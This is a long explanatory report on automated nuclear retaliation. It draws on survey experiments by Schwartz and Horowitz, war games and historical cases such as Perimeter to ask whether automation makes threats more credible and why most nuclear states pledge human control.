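Respondents who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide (about 400 people per group). They were also more reluctant to cross the red line: 20% strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Even so, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia, depending on the version.

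The automated version stated that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. This may have exaggerated the effect, because a real system might let him override the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence, and the matching one about Putin in the other version, for a second study of about 1,060 respondents in February 2024. The automated threat was still more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to back down.

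This might mean that people back down only if they think nobody can stop the machine, as the theory of tying hands would predict. But the effect in the second study was in the same direction as in the first, just less precisely estimated, so the results may not really differ. A third study also used the softer wording and found an effect on backing down.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
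| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 Britons | About 1,060 Britons | 117 members of Parliament |
| Nuclear threats each person read | One | One | Both |
| Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
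| Fear of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

### The fear of accidents

In the first study, automation also raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by more than 13 points. Respondents therefore thought that automation made a nuclear strike more likely by about the same amount whether or not NATO crossed the line.

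For a target that weighs gains and losses, these two effects nearly cancel out. In the earlier worked example, the target gains 10 by crossing the line if nobody retaliates and loses 90 if it suffers a nuclear strike. With those payoffs, a 12.3-point rise in the chance of retaliation lowers the value of crossing the line by 12.3, and a 13-point rise in the chance of a mistaken strike lowers the value of holding back by 11.7. The machine would leave the target worse off whichever it chose, and would improve holding back relative to crossing the line by only 0.6.

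Respondents still became more opposed to crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may itself persuade a target to back down. That would make more sense if respondents thought backing down would reduce the risk of an accident, either because NATO aircraft near Estonia would make a false alarm more likely or because Putin would turn the machine off once he had won.

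Earlier surveys found similar worries. For *Emerging technology and nuclear security*, Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers. They concluded that new technologies increase nuclear risk but may also create opportunities for disarmament. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a large majority of the 85 experts thought technologies such as AI made unintended nuclear escalation more likely.

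*Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, a summary by the Vienna research centre VCDNP of a talk the two gave in October 2020, gives a much larger sample of 427 experts, though that may be the number they invited. Most respondents considered AI, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles all destabilising, but they ranked hypersonic missiles, which a person launches, as the most disruptive.

Schwartz and Horowitz also cite a 2024 study by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, which found that Americans tend to see autonomous weapons as prone to accidents. None of this earlier work tested whether such fears make anyone give in to a threat.

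### Members of Parliament

A government cares more about how foreign politicians would react than about how ordinary citizens would, though politicians pay attention to public opinion. The third study therefore surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs) through the polling company YouGov. About 67% were Labour, compared with 61% of all MPs.

With so few MPs, two separate groups might have differed by chance. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore used a within-subjects design, showing every MP both versions of the nuclear threat in random order so that they could compare each MP's two answers. Research they cite found that such designs can reduce the margin of error by 20% to 58%.

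However, respondents who read both versions can see what has changed and may guess what the researchers hope to find. They may also repeat their first answer to appear consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz point to studies in which neither problem distorted the results much, but the difference in design still makes it harder to compare MPs with the public.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the MPs' average answers. Before reading either nuclear threat, the MPs read a vaguer one in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons.

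| Version of the threat | Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Effectiveness of the threat, on a seven-point scale | Chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague warning | 34.3% | 2.5 | Not asked |
| Nuclear threat without automation | 38.5% | 2.8 | 26.3% |
| Nuclear threat with automation | 39.1% | 3.0 | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to what MPs thought Russia would do, but support for crossing the red line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated. In a group of 117, that is a net change of roughly ten people. The nine-point figure comes from sorting answers into support and everything else. On the full seven-point scale, the average moved by only 0.18 of a point, though this was still statistically significant.

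### Backing down without believing more

MPs became more willing to back down even though they did not think retaliation was more likely, so if the result is real, something else must have changed their minds.

One of Schwartz and Horowitz's two explanations is that MPs were less sure of their estimate of the chance of nuclear use when a machine was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. For example, an MP might put the chance at 35% to 43% under Putin's control and 10% to 68% under a machine's. The midpoint is 39% in both cases, but a cautious person might back down only in the second.

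The researchers compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the consequences of being wrong could be so severe. But a 39% chance of a nuclear strike is frightening enough to justify backing down from Putin himself, so the size of the disaster cannot explain a difference between the two versions. The comparison works only if people dislike not knowing the odds, in addition to disliking the odds themselves.

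Research on cyber weapons offers some support for the idea that uncertainty can make people more cautious. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in an interview for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) that her players' response to uncertainty surprised her. Scholars had expected uncertainty to cause escalation, but in her games it made players confused and anxious and slowed them down. British MPs who were unsure what a Russian machine would do might have become more cautious for the same reason.

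The other explanation is political. An MP who wanted to stay out of the war might find it easier to tell voters that Britain faced an unprecedented machine than that it had given in to another of Putin's threats. The machine would then provide an excuse, even if it didn't change anyone's estimate of the danger.

The study can't show which explanation is right, and the public results are also only partly explained. In the first study, the belief that Russia would carry out its threat accounted for only a little over a quarter of the link between automation and opposition to crossing the line. Most of the link must have come from something else, such as fear of accidents. MPs did not share that fear to a significant degree, perhaps because they expected a government to test such a system thoroughly before using it.

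The MPs' result may also have been partly luck. The change involved about ten people, and automation had no significant effect on the other two questions. The finding would be more convincing if another group of politicians gave the same answers, particularly in a country that Russia or China might threaten in this way.

### When nobody can be sure the machine is on

The main limitation of all three studies is that respondents could take the machine's existence as given. Intelligence agencies had confirmed the order in both versions, but this added much more credibility to the automated threat, because Putin might still back down after giving an order, while a computer known to be on leaves little doubt that the threat will be carried out.

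A real government would have trouble providing that proof. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in August 2026 that it would be unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A government could also gain the benefits of automation by falsely claiming to have an automated weapon, and other governments know this. The two researchers think such claims might be more believable from an autocrat who distrusts the army, or from a leader who is losing a war and needs to gamble. Spies and intercepted messages might help a target decide whether to believe the claims.

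Doubt about whether the machine is on could weaken the effect of automation. Suppose automation raises the expected chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points among people who are certain that the machine is on. If they thought there was only a 30% chance that it was on, and the effect shrank in proportion, the increase would be roughly 3.7 points.

Fear might not fall in proportion, though. If MPs backed down because of uncertainty, doubt about the machine might even strengthen the effect. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test this. In their August article, they called their effects "meaningful but modest" and noted that many respondents did not change their views.

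The evidence is also about a crisis in which Russia has already invaded and made its threat. It does not show how people would react to a machine that a rival had kept running for years, like the one Herman Kahn imagined. People might get used to such a machine.

### What teams did when an enemy could disable their command system

The British respondents were the targets of a threat and had no machine of their own, whereas players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) decided how to use a country's nuclear forces. The 115 games involved 580 players at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16% had expertise in nuclear weapons.

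Teams of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which had the same military strength as its nuclear-armed rival, "Other State". In the first scenario, the rival stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from a list of actions and explaining their strategy in their own words.

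The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a way to hack its rival's nuclear command and control system and whether it was told that the rival could hack its own, in all four combinations. Teams with a vulnerable system were told that an attack would probably succeed, that it would cut off their ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown time, and that it was unclear how to fix the problem.

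Vulnerable teams were no more likely to use nuclear weapons, though many scholars would expect them to fire before they lost the ability to. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and in the second only teams that could hack their rival did. Among teams with this ability, 21% of those with no weakness of their own used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those that were also vulnerable. Many players on vulnerable teams said that the weakness had made them more restrained.

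Some vulnerable teams instead changed who or what could launch their weapons. Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" turned to predelegation or even automation, a phrase that combines two quite different choices. Their examples show the range:

- One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces" and to make clear that a first strike would get the enemy killed too.
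- Another wanted to protect its command system by disabling it and moving to "an autonomous level".
- A third told lower-level commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to inform the rival.
- A fourth planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or if "we lose the war".

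These plans are rare evidence of people choosing something like automated retaliation and wanting an enemy to know. Schneider and colleagues suggest that teams meant the plans partly as a deterrent signal, to make the rival less confident that hacking would work. The plans would then show two of the four signs of a commitment device: publicity and a wish to persuade the adversary.

The teams mostly wanted to ensure retaliation, though. Their problem was technical, since their orders might not get through, and no one had suggested that their leaders might lack resolve. The fourth team was the exception, because it was trying to make a doubtful threat credible. A leader who has lost a conventional war has strong reasons not to start a nuclear one, so a promise to do so is hard to believe unless somebody or something else will carry it out. The team's plan resembles the threat in the Estonia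 scenario.

It is less clear how many of these plans involved a machine. The third team relied on officers. "Dead hand orders" might mean standing instructions to missile crews, and the fourth team gave its authority to "sites", which are staffed. The players were under time pressure and may not have distinguished between machines and people following orders. North Korea's law on automatic strikes has the same ambiguity.

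### A tripwire that an opponent would probably hit

The third team's plan would have been dangerous against a rival that behaved like the other players. Among the teams that could hack the enemy's command system in the second scenario, 82% of those with no weakness of their own did so, as did 92% of those that were vulnerable too. Just over 30% of the teams without this ability still included hacking in their plans. Players often regarded hacking as covert and less likely than an air strike to escalate a crisis.

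A war could start if one government ordered automatic nuclear retaliation for any attack on its command system while its rival saw such an attack as a quiet way to prevent war. Warning the rival might prevent this, which is presumably why the team wanted to inform it. But a warning would not prevent retaliation triggered by a computer fault that looked like an attack.

The games cannot show whether the warning would have worked, because each team wrote its plans against a fixed scenario instead of playing against another team. This makes the results easy to compare, but players could threaten automatic retaliation without finding out how a frightened opponent would respond. The British studies show how targets react to a machine, but not whether anyone would choose to build one.

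States can also strengthen a weak command system without automation. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more routes between them, so that no single attack could cut off the weapons. In her 2026 interview, Schneider acknowledged that such networks cost more and reduce central control, which is a serious drawback for nuclear weapons. A government that values control above all else may therefore keep a fragile system and be tempted to protect it with automation, much as the Soviet General Staff did.

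### Autonomy as a signal in a conventional war

A war game by the American research organisation RAND came closest to testing automation as a signal between two sides. The game, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, simulated a conventional conflict in which both humans and machines made decisions. During the fighting, players changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve and commitment.

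This is direct evidence that people may think of automation as a way to make a threat, even without a nuclear command system to protect. But players who can raise the setting during a conflict can also lower it, so raising it is more like putting forces on alert than throwing away a steering wheel. Enemies would also struggle to see a software setting, so in a real war they might never receive the signal.

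The game also gave reasons to doubt that the signal would help. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation players had not intended. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. They also thought crewed weapons might deter better than uncrewed ones. RAND called the study exploratory, so its findings are better treated as possibilities than as estimates of what governments would do.

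### A reason to claim a machine or to build one

Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that nuclear-armed states may have an incentive to automate, and two of their results suggest that doing so would have fewer drawbacks than they had expected. In the first study, the automated threat did not make the public significantly more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending or more opposed to nuclear disarmament than the same threat under Putin's control. Any explicit nuclear threat shifted those attitudes so far that automation could add little. MPs also did not expect more accidents from a machine, so the risk of accidents might not deter other politicians from automating.

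But a leader could get much of the gain in credibility by making the threat explicit. Among MPs, mentioning nuclear weapons raised the expected chance of their use by about four points, and automation added less than one. Explicit wording also accounted for roughly two thirds of the increase in the threat's effectiveness. In the first public study, 35% of respondents thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat.

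The studies give a leader who still wants the extra effect a better reason to claim to have a machine than to build one. Respondents reacted to what they believed about the machine, which did not have to exist. A successful bluff would produce the same reaction without the risk of an accidental launch or loss of control, though a failed one would make later threats harder to believe. The war-game team that promised retaliation from every nuclear site may have had a bluff in mind, because it put the word "announce" in quotation marks in its plan.

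## Why most states profess human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states say they will keep nuclear weapons under human control, a promise that restricts them little. It rules out automated launch, which none of them has publicly sought, and leaves them free to use AI in most of the work surrounding a launch. Why they don't want automated launch is less clear. The best-supported explanation is that they fear an accidental war, though it also matters that leaders want to keep their own power and are confident that their forces can survive an attack.

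Governments usually say they promise human control because of the risk of escalation, according to SIPRI (2025). That is plausible, but a government that made the promise for convenience would probably say the same, so the circumstances in which states made their promises are better evidence of their motives.

### How Washington came to make its pledge

In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former Biden administration officials Chris McGuire and Pranay Vaddi described how the American pledge began. In 2021 a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the United States promise not to use AI for such decisions. He remembers Pentagon staff answering, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" He says the pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear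 Posture Review almost because they "had bigger fish to fry".

If the Pentagon had been considering automated retaliation, its staff would probably have argued over that sentence. McGuire is recalling a conversation from years earlier, and staff who knew of a secret programme might have feigned surprise. But his account fits the public record, in which American officials worry about delayed missile programmes and old command networks, and rarely about whether a president would be willing to retaliate.

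McGuire also said the administration meant to use the pledge to get a commitment from China. Vaddi said the administration worked on this for a couple of years before Biden and Xi made their 2024 statement. He wouldn't call the statement an agreement, but he considered it a success that both governments had published the same sentence.

### Seven possible reasons

The American case supports two explanations, that the United States gave up little by making the pledge and that the pledge was useful for putting pressure on rivals. There are at least five others, and a government could have several reasons at once. The table lists what we would expect to see if each were the main reason.

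| Reason for professing human control | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Leaders refuse to give up personal power over war | The most centralised states avoid automation most firmly, and refuse to predelegate too |
| Survivable forces already make retaliation believable | States with weaker forces, or leaders who fear decapitation, are the ones tempted |
| False alarms and hacking make a machine too dangerous | States that do automate keep the system off in peacetime and keep people where they could catch an error |
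| A rival could not verify the software | States rarely build such machines but often claim to have them |
| Allies and the public would object | Democracies with many allies promise more, and earlier, than autocracies |
| The pledge costs little | Officials accept it easily, keep AI for other tasks and avoid binding versions |
| The pledge puts pressure on rivals | Whoever makes it asks rivals to match it |

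### Leaders who want to keep the decision

A machine that fired regardless of what the president wanted would take away the office's most consequential power. In McGuire's words, "Pressing the button must stay with the president." China's Communist Party guards its control of the armed forces just as closely, and Russian doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for a president who has dominated the state for a quarter of a century. Schwartz and Horowitz think leaders in general are reluctant to give up personal control over crucial decisions.

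But two of the most centralised states have moved furthest towards automation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, and North Korea has its law on automatic strikes. The United States, where power is less concentrated, for decades gave military commanders standing authority to retaliate. If leaders' desire for power determined how far states automate, the pattern should have been closer to the reverse.

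Centralised rule can create a need for a machine that can order a nuclear launch. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) cites the nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis, who describes the Soviet Union as a deeply hierarchical state whose leaders feared that everything beneath them would collapse if they died. A ruler in that position might trust a machine more than a general, because a machine cannot plot a coup. Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of the Kremlin, but this point does not depend on his politics.

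The contradiction mostly disappears once we consider when the machine would act. A back-up that fires only after the leader is dead takes no power from him while he is alive, whereas a machine like Herman Kahn's would overrule a living president. Leaders' self-interest therefore helps explain why no state has built a true commitment device, but it does much less to explain why most states also lack a back-up like Perimeter.

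### Forces that survive an attack

The states with the most reason to doubt that they could retaliate have been the most tempted to automate. Soviet specialists calculated that a full-scale attack would leave the Soviet Union able to launch only a small fraction of its missiles. Kim Jong Un has reason to fear a strike on himself. The United States, with hundreds of warheads at sea, has shown little interest in automating. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike forces, because this would reduce the temptation to automate, at least for defensive purposes.

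China fits this explanation less well. Its arsenal is much smaller than America's, and its leaders cannot be sure how much would survive a surprise attack, yet they profess human control and apparently keep most warheads in storage. India and Pakistan have even smaller arsenals and make similar promises. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a state that fears losing its second-strike capability may automate more, but may also respond by diversifying its forces or adopting launch on warning. China seems to be diversifying its forces and moving to launch on warning.

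Submarines guarantee that the United States could use nuclear weapons on behalf of Estonia or Taiwan, but not that a president would choose to. Washington has not automated these more doubtful threats either, so it must have some reason other than survivable forces for keeping the president in charge.

### False alarms and hacking

Fear of accidents may well explain why most states profess human control, because people who worked on these systems cited it even though they had no pledge to defend. General Danilevich said that the Soviets abandoned a fully automatic trigger because it might start a war by mistake. For the same reason, the Americans never connected their sensors to their command rockets.

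People can catch a mistaken command that automated equipment would obey. According to Podvig's *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), the central command post of the Soviet rocket forces once sent a preliminary command in error. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. The command could not have launched anything by itself, since the system also needed signs of an attack. But if equipment had obeyed every valid message, the whole force would have lost one of its two safeguards.

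Modern software can also fail or be hacked. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the flight-control system behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and the automated trading that contributed to a sudden stock-market crash in 2010. The market recovered, but a bombed city would not. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn that a third party might start a war between its enemies by hacking an automated system.

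Machine-learning systems need examples to learn from, but Su and colleagues note that there have been very few nuclear crises. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that peacetime data differ from the data a system would receive in a crisis. A warning system could therefore perform well for years in peacetime and then fail in its first crisis.

Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee that errors will be caught. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had human operators, as Chatham House points out. People catch errors when they have time, independent information and permission to disobey, and they might have none of these in a nuclear crisis.

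### When would automation make a country safer?

Some illustrative numbers show how the danger of accidents compares with the benefit of deterrence. Suppose a country faces a 0.1% chance each year of a deliberate nuclear attack. It installs a machine that halves this risk to 0.05% but adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a false launch. Leaving aside the tiny chance of both in one year, the total is

0.05% + 0.1% = 0.15%

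so the machine makes nuclear war half as likely again. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such disaster rises from about 4.9% to 7.2%.

More generally, let *a* be the yearly risk of attack, *r* the share of attacks that the machine prevents and *f* the added risk of a false launch. The machine reduces the total only if

*r* × *a* > *f*

If the risk of attack is 0.1% a year and the machine prevents half of attacks, the risk of a false launch must be below 0.05% a year. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

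| Assumption changed | Yearly risk without the machine | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| False launches are rarer, at 0.02% a year | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| The country is in greater danger, with a 0.4% risk of attack | 0.40% | 0.30% |
| The machine prevents only one attack in twenty | 0.10% | 0.195% |
| Without the machine, a hurried leader has a 0.08% yearly risk of firing by mistake, which the machine removes | 0.18% | 0.15% |
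| The machine is on for 5% of the year, when half the risk of attack occurs | 0.10% | 0.08% |

The case for automation is therefore strongest for a country in great danger whose threats others doubt, and weakest for one that already deters attack. The case is also stronger if leaders have a back-up they trust enough to wait out a false alarm. Soviet veterans gave this as one of Perimeter's purposes.

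The last row helps explain why Perimeter stayed off in peacetime. But it is calculated as if a false launch were no more likely during a crisis than on any other day. If it were more than five times as likely, the benefit would disappear. Bruce Blair thought a crisis would clearly raise the danger. A rival might also respond by building its own machine. In the original example, a second machine with the same fault rate would bring the total to 0.25%.

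Nobody knows the real values, least of all the rate of false launches, because no one has decades of experience running such a system in automatic mode. A government that trusted its engineers could estimate that the risk is very low and conclude that it should automate. The uncertainty itself may hold most governments back, since they would learn that their estimate was wrong only by starting a nuclear war.

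### Why so few states bluff

A rival cannot inspect the code that would launch a missile, so a government that automated its launch decisions might take on all the risks without convincing anyone that it had done so. This is a sensible reason not to build such a system but a poor reason to profess human control, because the easiest response to the problem is to claim to have the system without building it.

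Yet hardly any state bluffs about automated launch. North Korea's law may be partly a bluff, and Dmitry Medvedev's joke about the "Dead Hand" played on the fear of such systems. Other governments have not tried, which suggests that even claiming to have automated launch has drawbacks. Rivals might build automated systems in response or strike early in a crisis, and allies might be alarmed. Schwartz and Horowitz propose that states add another disincentive by declaring that they would impose sanctions on any country they caught developing automated launch.

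No one can verify a state's pledge to keep humans in control of its weapons, any more than they can verify a claim that the weapons are automated. Governments make these pledges anyway, presumably because a false promise of restraint is less dangerous to them than a false threat.

### Allies and voters

The three Western nuclear powers made the earliest and broadest promises of human control, as one would expect if allies and voters mattered. But Russia, China and India have since made promises too, and the Russian and Chinese governments have little to fear from voters.

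There is also little sign that anyone demanded the American pledge. Neither McGuire nor Vaddi mentions pressure from an ally when explaining it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research showing that the public widely opposes lethal autonomous weapons but that this opposition can be changed. A democratic government that automated its weapons would no doubt face protests, but most voters never noticed the American decision, and fear of protests seems to have played only a small part in it.

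Countries without nuclear weapons have even less influence. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the December 2026 conference at which members of the nuclear ban treaty appealed for human control. Melissa Parke, president of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the meeting had still affected those states, according to an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). She cited a British inquiry into veterans of nuclear tests and a French law on compensation, but neither concerns human control over missile launches.

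### A promise that leaves most uses of AI alone

The explanation that best fits the record is that states give up little by pledging human control. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the research centre that Horowitz directs, observes that governments have found a machine that decides to launch "relatively easy to disavow". It adds that they have not formally renounced one, and that states like to keep their options open while a technology is new.

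States that profess human control are keeping the uses of AI they want. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, found that all five stress human oversight and value AI for detecting threats and supporting decisions. McGuire calls a ban on AI throughout the command system "profoundly wrong", because the technology could greatly improve early warning. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, takes the same position in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. It rejects letting a computer decide, but wants the Pentagon to use AI to judge how an enemy might react.

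Critics of the pledge think much of the danger lies in the uses it permits. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, warned in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the most serious risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions. Podvig worries most about the point at which Russia assesses a warning and issues the preliminary command, and the point at which the United States assesses warnings. He argues that if people act automatically at those points, it may not matter that they are in the loop.

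The American pledge also covers "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which a pledge that gave up nothing would not need to do. But its supporters may not read it that strictly. McGuire said that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but that once they "start flying either way, all bets are off". He expected that AI would then be making many decisions, perhaps including some about nuclear use. Retaliation comes after that point. On this view, human control matters most before a nuclear war, and an automatic reply to a nuclear attack belongs to the part of the problem that officials have thought about least.

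Vaddi described another grey area, in which a president approves a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and attack the targets without further approval. He was imagining a future perhaps 30 years away and said that no American nuclear delivery system works like this now. McGuire would forbid fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

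### Asking rivals to do the same

Washington used its pledge to put pressure on rivals, but that aim is a weaker explanation for why other states made theirs. Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons* reported that an American official publicly urged China and Russia in 2024 to match the Western promise. Pakistan has asked every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle. China and Russia have not campaigned in the same way.

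This motive is closely tied to the fear of accidents. A faulty automated system in Russia would threaten American cities, so the United States gains from Russian restraint even if it never planned to automate its own weapons. A government can more easily ask for that restraint if it has already promised its own.

### An automatic mode under a mountain

A state could also profess human control while keeping an automatic system in reserve, as Russia may be doing. In September 2026 the *Sunday Times*, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published documents about Object 1335, a command post deep inside a mountain in the Urals. The Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), repeated their finding that large quantities of building materials went there between 2018 and 2024.

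Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped upgrade the post, had written in a newspaper for missile veterans that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. As Khodorkovsky explains the terms, a person still makes the final decision in the automated mode. In the automatic mode, once leaders switch the system on, it can launch without another human decision if its conditions are met.

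Khodorkovsky sees an enormous difference between a system that relies on an officer and one that is fully automatic, while Podvig thinks the difference is small. In Podvig's view, an officer under a mountain who turns a key when a red light comes on does much the same as a wire from the light to the lock. He adds that the system could already run automatically in the 1980s, though the Soviets did not operate it that way, and that the upgrade did not "reactivate" anything because Russia had never switched the system off for good. His story of the mistaken command suggests that the officer may matter more than he thinks, at least when something looks wrong.

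Khalin's statement comes from one retired general and does not show that Russia has ever planned to use the automatic mode. But Russia's loosely worded 2026 pledge would arguably allow that mode, so a promise of human control is weak evidence that no such machine exists.

Moscow is not hiding the system very carefully either. The day after Rossiyskaya Gazeta's report, the state broadcaster Vesti (2026) quoted Mikhail Khodaryonok, a military commentator and colonel, as saying that no enemy could escape retaliation by paralysing Russia's leaders, because Perimeter would set off the nuclear forces. The contrast between this warning in state media and the reassurance from Russian diplomats could be deliberate ambiguity, which would give Russia some deterrent benefit without an official threat. It could equally be the result of journalists following a popular story. In either case, the warning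 concerns leaders who are dead or cut off, not leaders who might lose their nerve.

### The Soviet proposal to tell the enemy

Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Soviet Communist Party's department for the defence industry, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was receiving too little attention. As Khodorkovsky describes the plan, leaders who expected a nuclear war would have turned on the automatic mode and formally told the enemy they had done so.

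This plan is the closest thing to a deliberate commitment device yet found in the files of a major nuclear power. A machine would have made the final decision, and the enemy would have been told in advance. Telling the enemy makes sense mainly as deterrence, although it is unclear from the accounts of the memorandum whether leaders could have switched the system off. The Soviet leadership does not seem to have adopted the plan. Podvig and Khodorkovsky give no reason, and Belyakov's complaint seems as consistent with bureaucratic neglect as with a considered refusal.

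The plan was for a crisis, when a government might abandon a promise made in calmer times. O'Brien argues in *AI is starting to Rule the Battlefield* that the war in Ukraine is taking people out of the loop in conventional weapons, and that war can quickly change attitudes that seemed settled. A leader who was losing a war might feel the same pressure over nuclear weapons.

Few states could automate their weapons quickly. Perry World House argues that armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Russia already has most of the equipment, so its leaders might only need to switch it to a different mode. Another state would have to connect sensors, codes and launchers during a war, with little chance to test them. Announcing an automatic system would be much easier than building one that worked.

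### Does a pledge throw away useful uncertainty?

Some strategists value keeping an enemy uncertain, and a state that professes human control gives the enemy less to worry about. In the earlier worked example, a 6% suspicion that a retaliatory machine existed and was switched on was enough to deter an attacker. If a pledge cuts that suspicion to 2%, the expected chance of retaliation falls to 6.8%, below the 10% threshold, and the attacker goes ahead.

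A pledge of human control makes a state's threats less credible only if the enemy believes the pledge, which it cannot check. The loss is also small for a state that leaves its enemies uncertain in other ways. The United States still refuses to say exactly when it would use nuclear weapons, and a promise that the president will decide does not reveal what the president would choose. A state with weak forces and few other ways to deter would lose more, which may be one reason North Korea has made no such promise.

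However, an accidental war would destroy both the country that made the pledge and its rival. If vague fear of an American automated launch system prevented one attack in twenty, it would lower a yearly risk of attack from 0.1% to 0.095%. But silence could also encourage a rival to build its own system. If that system had a 0.1% yearly risk of a false launch, and silence made the rival just five percentage points more likely to build it, the added risk would cancel the gain.

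This reply is persuasive if pledges influence rivals, but there is little evidence that they do. China accepted human control in 2024 after two years of American effort, but nobody has shown that it would otherwise have automated anything. The pledge still looks reasonable, since a well-armed state gained little from the uncertainty it gives up.

### What the cases can tell apart

The United States is the best-documented case but one of the least helpful for choosing between explanations. It has a powerful president, submarines, a history of false alarms, many allies and an interest in restraining its rivals, and any one of these would probably have led it to profess human control. McGuire's account shows that the pledge met little resistance but doesn't explain why nobody at the Pentagon wanted an automated system.

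The Soviet Union is a more informative case because the crew in Perimeter's bunker would have acted only after their leaders were dead or out of reach, so keeping people there gave the leaders no extra power. Fear of a mistaken launch explains the crew much better, and Danilevich gave that reason for rejecting a fully automatic trigger. North Korea also suggests that a leader's desire to keep power is a weak explanation for human control. Its ruler guards his power as closely as any leader, but fear of a decapitation strike led him to threaten an automatic one.

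Party control, fear of accidents and a promise not to use nuclear weapons first would each lead China to keep warheads in storage and call for human control. Outsiders therefore can't tell from China's behavior which of these matters most to Xi, and without internal documents they can only guess.

A more demanding promise would reveal more about a state's motives than the present ones do. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a treaty against automated launch that each member would also write into its own law, so that breaking it would have more serious consequences even though nobody could verify compliance. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, would add regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. A government that mainly feared accidents should see some value in such measures, while one that liked the pledge because it demanded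 little would find reasons to refuse. Military secrecy could also explain a refusal, so acceptance would be stronger evidence of a state's motives. Kimball notes that the nuclear-armed states have not yet held sustained talks even on how to put the existing principle into practice.
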